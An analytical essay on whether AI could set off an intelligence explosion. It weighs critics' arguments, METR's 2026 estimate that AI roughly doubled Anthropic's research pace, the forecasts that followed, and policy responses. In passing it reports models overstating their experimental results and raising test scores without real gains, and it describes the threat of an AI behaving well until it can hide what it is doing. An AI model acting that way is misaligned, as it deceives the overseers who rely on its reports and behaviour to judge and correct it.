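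The step from AI to AI+ assumes that people will build AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children and copying a human brain in software are not obviously extendible methods. Beyond a certain point, a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, and so far it has been. Companies have repeatedly made language models more capable by using more computing power, better data and better algorithms.

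Chalmers's step from AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, to AI++, which is far more intelligent, depends on his proportionality thesis that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than 100-fold in 49 generations. If each gain is only half the previous one, intelligence levels off, as in the objection to Good. The thesis only has to hold until AI is far more intelligent than people.

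### Would the gains last?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the proportionality thesis. He is willing to assume that AI could approach human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

Chalmers's main example is that Alan Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance, though the difference in design ability between them seems fairly small. Thorstad replies that one example from the start of computing, when many discoveries were easy, can't show that large gains would continue. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both replies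 are right, so Chalmers's paper gives the thesis little direct support.

Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, so the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and only a huge increase in spending kept Moore's law going.

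The chip example supports the intelligence-explosion argument. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort had to double only about four times. Dividing 21 by four gives research returns of about 5, far above 1, the threshold at which a feedback loop accelerates. If better chips had increased the supply of researchers, progress could have sped up even as ideas became much harder to find. The estimates for AI software are much closer to 1, so Thorstad's concern is more serious for software.

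He also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast. But research that ran ten times as fast would still fit a decade of progress into a year. Physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the heat that chips produce, will eventually stop growth, but AI could far surpass people before it reached them.

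Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. A linear gain can be larger than it sounds, though, as the Elo scale for chess shows. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that had consistently grown exponentially, and said they had not found a plausible one. METR's time horizon, which appeared in 2025, is an obvious candidate, although it mostly measures success at software tasks.

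Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His argument is therefore strongest against growth over many orders of magnitude. A takeoff that stopped once AI was much better than the best people could still happen, and it could be dangerous.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, published the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, written for MIRI, the AI research institute he helped found.

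Chollet argued that intelligence can't be separated from a body, an upbringing and a culture. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up in the wild never properly learn language. In his view, improving an AI's "brain" would therefore achieve little unless its surroundings improved too. Yudkowsky accepted that any mind needs some experience, but said this doesn't show that it needs a lot. He suggested that an AI might learn to use an octopus's body in three days. He added that chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, yet humans still became much more capable than chimpanzees.

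Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a blog post that MIRI quotes, called this "not a promising sign". The average includes worlds with no patterns, where a coin that has landed heads a thousand times is no more likely to land heads again. In a world with patterns, some methods work on a much wider range of problems than others. For example, a rule that learns how biased a coin is is more general than one that always gives heads a 73 percent chance.

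Chollet also argued that if intelligence limited achievement, people with exceptionally high IQs would have extraordinary power, and they don't. This is weak evidence about AI, because human brains are all very similar. As Yudkowsky pointed out, Einstein's brain was not 100 times as large as other people's or 10,000 times as fast.

Chollet went further and said brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast, with computers no faster than before, progress might become 50 times as fast. That is optimistic, because if labour and experiments have equal weight, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research at most about 32 times as fast, unless labour can replace computing power fairly easily. But even a tenfold speed-up would mean Chollet was wrong about brains.

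### Does science move in a straight line?

Chollet's other main argument was that science already improves itself, since each discovery helps with the next, yet it progresses at a steady pace despite exponential growth in the number of scientists. *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) had illustrated this with a simple model. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random difficulty. Researchers arrive one at a time, with the same amount of effort available, and choose the discoveries that will have the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

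He then imagined an AI that uses each discovery to make itself faster. Each discovery adds less knowledge than the one before, so the AI's total knowledge approaches a limit. Its speed also levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, so progress slows towards zero.

This conclusion follows from the assumption that there is only a finite amount to discover. We can't tell from the model whether an AI would stop improving just above human level or a million times beyond it. Chollet noted that progress might look exponential at first if enough big discoveries remained.

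François Chollet's historical evidence was that physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous half-century, and that mathematics was moving no faster than in 1920. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science, but he blamed bureaucracy and the need to educate every new scientist from scratch, and argued that neither need apply to AI. He also noted that the world economy reinvests its own output and has grown exponentially.

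The claim about mathematics is now out of date. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who describes how AI models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. The companies used vastly more computing power over that period, as Chollet would expect, but progress was clearly not linear.

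Chollet called self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" in the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, but said it typically doesn't explode, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Hanson had similarly argued that a burst of mutual improvement usually runs out quickly. Yudkowsky answered that clever agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them.

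### Is there one thing that could explode?

People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but machines may not follow this pattern. If "intelligence" isn't a single quantity, saying that it could explode might make no sense.

Chalmers anticipated this objection and restated his argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps a system create other systems with more of the same ability, so that the ability could grow explosively. Other abilities would grow too if they improved along with it, or if systems that were better at programming could build separate systems that had them. Chalmers thought this more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness.

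This answers the objection, but the explosion could still be very uneven. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. An AI might become a superb AI researcher and still be mediocre at much else, at least until it built something better.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes individual intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using tools. People today can do far more than their distant ancestors, mostly because they have better tools. But this doesn't rule out an explosion, since an AI could use its programming ability to make better tools for itself.

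The growth might also happen in a group rather than a single mind. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, compare the next intelligence explosion to earlier social changes such as the evolution of multicellular life and human culture. They expect human-level AI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. Yudkowsky had told Chollet that it makes little difference whether an AI is one agent or a hundred if they pursue their goals coherently.

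In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large swarms of agents will bring dramatic gains. An example from Yudkowsky supports this doubt. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat thousands of chess players who had coordinated their moves online, and Yudkowsky used the game to argue that people combine their thinking badly and that a single AI might outdo all of them. Companies can copy AI agents easily, but if the agents also combine their thinking badly, a takeoff would depend more on improving each agent.

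### Lambert's "lossy" loop

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to become central to AI development and to cause destabilizing social changes within a few years. But he thinks progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. An explosion requires AI to keep improving itself, each new model to bring bigger improvements than the last, and the process to continue without losing efficiency. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three conditions.

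One source of friction is that AI does best at research with a single, clear target. Agents can already reduce a language model's test loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. But a model with a lower loss isn't necessarily more helpful to users. Lambert says over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which he considers a very different skill from improving one number.

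Patel replies that methods developed for narrow targets often work more generally. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also worked well for generating text and images. He suggests other measurable targets, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

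Much AI progress also comes from better training data, which might seem harder to automate. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that the data explained more of the improvement in the first stage of training than the designs did. The data improved mostly through better filtering and better artificial text. Patel argues that machine-learning researchers can do this work without being experts in other fields, so an AI that replaced them could do it too.

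This partly answers Lambert. AI researchers would have plenty of measurable work to do, but someone would still have to notice when a model scored higher without actually improving.

Lambert also relies on the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. In support, Lambert quotes a passage citing a study that found patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Chollet, who shares Lambert's conclusion, had dismissed patent counts because they measure how many people work in a field rather than how fast it advances.

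A self-improvement loop can keep compounding despite losses. If friction wastes half of a 20 percent gain in every round, the remaining 10 percent still compounds. For progress to become linear, the losses have to grow with each round. Lambert expects more waste and repetition as companies use more agents, but so far METR's finding that Anthropic's progress sped up is evidence against his view.

### Naam's weak loop

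Naam argued in September 2026 that the AI self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, but sees no evidence that a sudden explosion is coming soon. Smith summarizes Naam's reasons as follows: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power, and progress hasn't yet accelerated.

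Naam cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which also found the loop too weak, so the two findings aren't independent. How far the loop falls short depends heavily on how much AI is helping. Suppose research returns are 1 and Naam measures the loop's strength as Cunningham and colleagues do. A loop five to ten times too weak would then mean that the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 had raised Anthropic's research effort by only about 30 to 60 percent. If AI had instead made the staff four times as productive, as they estimated, the loop would be too weak by a factor of less than two.

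METR later guessed that AI caused most of a rough doubling in Anthropic's pace, an estimate that falls between these figures. It weakens Naam's claim that progress hasn't accelerated, although it relies partly on unpublished data from Anthropic. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also describes, make a version of the argument that doesn't depend on Naam's claim. They accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each further gain takes more resources than the last and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find.

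Naam says he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His calculation gives reason to doubt that the loop could sustain itself in 2026, but it doesn't rule out a stronger loop later, because better AI could take over more of the research.

### What is the "self"?

Salvaggio thinks the phrase "recursive self-improvement" doesn't make clear what is improving what. When a model trains on problems with checkable answers, each right answer makes it more likely to produce similar text. This works well for code and mathematics, but he sees no reason to assume it also improves the other abilities an AI would need to keep improving itself.

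In his view, every such loop depends on some automatic signal replacing human judgement. Without varied input from outside, he expects the loop to behave like a microphone placed too close to a loudspeaker, which turns sound into a howl. The howl gets louder very quickly until the amplifier reaches its limit, so the comparison also implies, though he may not have intended it, that a feedback loop can be powerful and still amplify the wrong thing. For example, an AI might rapidly raise its own test scores without becoming a better researcher.

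Salvaggio's best evidence is an experiment in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers and had to design and run their own studies. The researchers who wrote those papers then judged the results. The agents handled the engineering, but they didn't respond well to feedback or start over when an approach clearly wasn't working. This shows that those agents couldn't do an essential part of a researcher's job, but it leaves open whether later agents could.

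The question about the "self" is less of a problem, because Ord's broad definition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* already covers an AI that builds a separate system. The economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham say in a 2026 note for METR that they study recursive self-improvement to find out whether AI capabilities will grow faster. They can measure that without deciding what counts as the "self".

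### From possible to probable

One plausible way for self-improvement to continue without exploding is enough to refute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" occur. A blog post from CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, gives an example in which the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. AI then improves at an increasing rate, but its progress is barely faster than linear. Between step 1,000 and step 2,000, intelligence grows only about 2.2-fold. Designing AI may not work like this, but Good gave no reason to rule it out.

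To show that an explosion is unlikely, critics need evidence about how AI research actually behaves:

| Critic | What the critic expects | What would make an explosion unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | Fast growth that doesn't last | Returns drop sharply before AI is far beyond people |
| Chollet | Roughly linear progress | AI can't get around bottlenecks elsewhere in research |
| Lambert | Rapid progress, but more linear than exponential | Losses grow with every round |
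| Naam | Very rapid progress without a sudden explosion soon | The loop stays too weak as AI takes over more research |
| Salvaggio | Gains mainly on tasks with checkable answers | Research judgement doesn't improve along with test scores |

Chollet and Lambert come closest to denying that AI progress will accelerate at all. Thorstad denies only that acceleration would last long enough to take AI orders of magnitude beyond human intelligence. Naam mainly argues that AI's self-improvement won't become a runaway process, though he also saw no acceleration when he wrote. Garicano and Imas accept the acceleration but doubt that it will lead to an intelligence explosion. Salvaggio objects to treating better scores on checkable tasks as proof that AI can improve itself, and makes no forecast of the overall pace of progress.

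The sceptics' forecasts still leave room for enormous change. In his introduction to Naam's article, Smith wrote that he was agnostic about an explosion, but that either way AI would probably soon be far better than people at most things.

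## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is almost certainly speeding up AI research at Anthropic, though it's hard to say by how much. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up. This is good evidence that AI has begun to help improve AI, but weaker evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

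### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment. They saw scores for unreleased models but, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, didn't try the models themselves.

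Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, such as making a program run faster.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses the scores of many models on many tests to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each test is. This lets researchers compare an old model that fails today's hard tests with a new one that gets nearly full marks on the old tests. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The new rate is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15.

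METR's 95 percent confidence interval for the 1.9 estimate is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their true ability, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Other companies may instead tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

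METR based its conclusion on more than the index, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms were improving and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers speed up. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

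According to Brinsa, the public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, but the private version added that the company might plausibly have passed that point. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic's safety policy treats a twofold speed-up from AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

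### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. The team guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas because AI wrote the code. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

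A comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, offers a more specific rival explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got a boost from using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason through problems before answering, as OpenAI had done earlier. When OpenAI began this training in 2024, its models' scores on the index started to rise about twice as fast. Epoch AI likewise dates a 90 percent acceleration in the best score on the index to April 2024. Nobody credited AI agents with that speed-up, because the agents of the time weren't good enough.

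This theory fits the dates and may help explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes other companies' models. It also illustrates how a lab's pace could double and then stay at the new level. METR's guess already allows for something like this in late 2025. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI has since become the main cause, so outsiders can't judge how well they address nostalgebraist's argument.

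### How much of the work does AI do?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. According to Anthropic's October securities filing, Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

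These figures are hard to convert into a speed-up. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Most of any larger gain must come from AI helping with work that people still lead.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much the growth in code might have raised researchers' output, though he says some of his colleagues disagree with him. Kwa (2026) started from an earlier Anthropic figure, an eightfold rise in code per contributor by the second quarter of 2026. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. In the simplest model, a researcher's output is then proportional to the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code means about 2.8 times as much output.

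Surprisingly, researchers get roughly three times as much done whether code substitutes well or poorly for other work. If it substitutes poorly, they will spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made coding more than 20 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If it substitutes well, they will spend more of their time coding, and a fourfold speed-up is enough.

The answer depends much more on how useful the extra code is. AI may write more lines to do the same job, and people ask it for programs they would never have written themselves. Kwa settled on about 2.5 times. By his formula, a 45-fold increase would mean 6.7 times as much research per person, but as a company produces more code, each line is less likely to be as useful as before.

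Staff give larger estimates when asked directly. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants typically said that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with a 30 percent gain a year earlier.

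People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's trial in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Today's models are far better, but METR has had trouble repeating the trial because programmers no longer want to work without AI.

### Good at experiments, weaker at ideas

Direct tests of AI help explain how it could speed up research so much without replacing the researchers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest measurements, published on 20 November. AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization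 tasks, public models usually match or beat the skilled people who took the same tests.

AI models do worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which METR asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

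In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested two models on a central part of AI research, inventing a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether AI can invent one.

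These failures are compatible with METR's estimate. A researcher with a good idea can get results much sooner if AI writes the code, runs the experiment and analyses the data, even if AI would never have had the idea. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". If the supply of good ideas doesn't grow, making experiments easier will help less and less.

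### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in three steps.

AI improves through better algorithms and larger training runs. If each used to supply half of the progress, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

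Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, research effort grows with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Cotra then increases her estimate to account for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, so the labour needed to maintain the new pace keeps rising. After several months of faster progress, she puts the gain at very roughly tenfold, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, which would lose time to coordination.

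Cotra points out that this is close to the staff's figure of 12, but her estimate is sensitive to every step. If algorithms used to supply half of the progress, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to 2.6 to 25 times as much labour, before the adjustment for harder ideas. Kwa used a simpler formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which gives labour slightly more weight than computing power and omits that adjustment. By that formula, doubling the pace takes only about 3.5 times as much labour.

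The difference affects what to expect next. If it took a tenfold increase in labour to double the pace, extra labour has a weak effect on progress, but AI is already adding a great deal of it. If a 3.5-fold increase was enough, extra labour has a stronger effect and AI has so far added less of it. Cotra emphasizes how quickly the labour might grow. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

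### Forecasts move to 2027

The AI Futures Project responded five days after METR published its assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. This roughly follows from METR's figures, since 80 percent of a 90 percent increase is 72 percent. By their estimate, Anthropic was five months ahead of the story in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the forecasters had updated their model, which simulates the path from automated coding to superintelligence. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the model had given a less than 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November.

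They then estimated when AI would reach the point where a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the trend in Anthropic's automation figures | Late 2027 |
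| Continue the rise in how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Kokotajlo previously gave even odds of reaching this point before 2029. In the update, he and his coauthors all expect it in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

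The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. All of them use data from one company, and some rely on its employees' or its models' opinions of how much AI helps. The February date also assumes METR's estimate is correct. A forecaster who gives a large speed-up a 4 percent chance, then sees evidence that is five times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't, should raise that probability to about 17 percent. A forecaster who trusts METR's access and judgement should raise it much further, but probably shouldn't rule out the other 96 percent of the simulations.

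Several of the calculations don't assume any further acceleration. If AI keeps improving at its new pace, it could take over AI research by the end of 2027 without an intelligence explosion. Davidson was more cautious about whether progress would then speed up further.

### Davidson's chain

Davidson asked what METR's findings implied about each step in his feedback loop, in which better AI adds research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort improves AI.

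He changed his mind most about how much labour better AI supplies. Over the past year, Anthropic's scores rose as much as they would have in about two years at the old pace. This apparently added far more labour than he would have expected. If that continues, the next two years' worth of progress could add much more.

Davidson changed his mind only slightly about how much extra labour increases total research effort. Anthropic's experience is evidence against only the most severe compute bottlenecks. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but he gave METR's finding only a little weight because METR wasn't confident and Anthropic had redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

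He became a bit more optimistic about how much progress a given amount of research effort produces. If some of the speed-up in late 2025 came from causes other than AI, progress may have become easier than he had thought. Sceptics who attribute less of the speed-up to AI's labour therefore have to attribute more of it to higher returns on research, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew faster.

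However, a single discovery can make progress easier for a while without improving the returns on later research. If nostalgebraist is right about reasoning training, Anthropic may have gained a year of fast progress from a method whose gains will eventually run out. Davidson's argument is stronger if the extra returns last.

The first link changed the most, so METR's findings shifted his timelines more than his estimate of the odds of an explosion. Full automation could come soon if the first link alone stayed strong for another year or two. An explosion requires the whole loop to keep strengthening itself after that, without faster growth in computing power. He thinks it "could still go either way".

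### Has the pace doubled, or is it still rising?

On the capabilities index, steady exponential progress appears as a straight line, and progress at twice the pace appears as a line twice as steep. In an intelligence explosion, the line would curve upward.

METR compared the average pace before and after October 2025. That comparison shows that the pace rose, but not that it is still rising. The two possibilities would also be hard to tell apart at first. Suppose scores are rising at 30 points a year, and the pace either stays there or doubles every year from now on:

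| Time from now | Points gained at a steady pace | Points gained if the pace doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| 6 months | 15 | 18 |
| 1 year | 30 | 43 |
| 2 years | 60 | 130 |
| 3 years | 90 | 303 |

After three months, the difference is only 0.7 points. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user who redrew METR's chart noted gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between models that seemed to be versions of the same system. Gaps of that size could hide the early part of an intelligence explosion.

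A third possibility is a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. Anthropic's scores rose sharply with Mythos, a family of models larger than its predecessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support this interpretation, but thinks the unreleased ones rule it out. By dprkay's estimate, a jump followed by scores rising 1.63 times as fast as before fits the data quite well. So there is reasonably good evidence that scores are now rising faster, but much less evidence that the pace keeps increasing.

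Another year or two of scores would help show whether the pace is rising, especially if Anthropic dated each model from when its staff could first use it rather than from its public release. A model may help build its successor for months before its own release. METR's task lengths would also suggest a rising pace if their doubling time fell from 3.6 months to three and then to two.

Progress at other companies could help test nostalgebraist's theory. OpenAI had already adopted large-scale reasoning training by 2024, so it can't get that boost again. If AI's help with research doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should speed up again as its researchers use AI more. If it doesn't, it will seem more likely that Anthropic sped up because it got the same boost from reasoning training later.

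A more direct measure would be how much computing power a company needs to reach a fixed score, recorded every few months. This would separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs. If the amount halved in six months, then in five, then in four, progress in algorithms would be accelerating. Anthropic evidently has such estimates, since they are among the material it redacted.

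Companies could also use experiments rather than polls to measure how much labour better AI adds. Programmers may refuse to work without AI, but they might agree to use the previous model for a few weeks. If a company randomly chose which teams got the newest model and compared how much useful research each team produced, it would learn how much the newer model helped. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether the gains were growing.

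## What has the takeoff argument been used to justify, and how have its predictions fared?

People have used the takeoff argument to defend nearly opposite policies, including building AI sooner and pausing it. They disagree partly because they emphasize different features of a takeoff. Several of their predicted dates for superhuman AI have passed without it, but almost none of the predictions that can be checked so far were about how fast a takeoff would go once it began.

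### One chance, or one winner

Yudkowsky concluded that researchers must solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, before anyone builds an AI that can improve itself. His conclusion depends mainly on the takeoff being sudden. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it, but if AI goes from harmless to uncontrollable in one step, they may not be able to fix it after the first failure.

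A gradual takeoff would give them more tries only if weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. Yudkowsky's example of an AI that behaves well until it can hide what it is doing suggests they may not. So his conclusion could hold even if takeoff took years.

Bostrom was more concerned with who would end up in control. In *Superintelligence* he asked whether one project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate the world. His answer depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If a takeoff lasts three months, the leader finishes three months before the rival starts. If it lasts five years, the rival starts when the leader is only a tenth of the way through. Bostrom therefore inferred concentration of power from a short takeoff, but the inference doesn't hold if rivals can steal the leader's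 work. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training an automated AI researcher, and perhaps the trained model too.

### Build it sooner

In his February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI considered short timelines and a slow takeoff the safest combination. If human-level AI came early, it would have fewer spare chips to take over, and companies might find it easier to coordinate. A slow takeoff would then give people time to learn from weaker systems. This argument also depends on how long takeoff lasts, but Altman used it as a reason to start early.

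This policy is based on Sandberg and Shulman's hardware-overhang argument. It works only if chips are still scarce when the AI arrives, and OpenAI has since bought chips on an enormous scale. The AI Futures Model also counts against it, because earlier takeoffs in that model tend to be faster.

OpenAI has become more cautious about speed. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it still aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but wrote that it didn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that the benefits of automated research didn't necessarily make rapid self-improvement worth pursuing. It promised to slow or stop development if it couldn't make its systems safe enough. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote more bluntly in an essay quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* that "no lab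 has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Altman called the essay important.

### Pause before the loop starts

When Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to 2027, they also called for companies to pause, or at least substantially slow, the development of the most capable AI. They would prefer an industry-wide pause first, followed by an international agreement between governments. They don't think companies are on track to align an AI that can do all AI research, and a misaligned one would be designing its own successors. Their argument depends on a near date and also on a short takeoff, since a takeoff of about a year would leave governments little time to negotiate.

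Vinge had drawn the opposite conclusion in 1993. He thought automation's economic and military advantages were so great that banning such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first. The people now asking for a slowdown mostly accept that this pressure is real. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by 1,400 employees of leading AI companies and quoted in *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories say the tools for a coordinated slowdown don't exist yet, and they want the option to use them.

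A pause that covered only the most capable models might leave most of a company's research running. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, an unreleased model, because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but researchers moved other work onto the free chips, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop.

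### Thresholds in company rules

The leading AI companies have written versions of the argument into their safety rules. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, AI crosses a threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if it causes a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, for which Anthropic sets these conditions:

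- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, and at twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.
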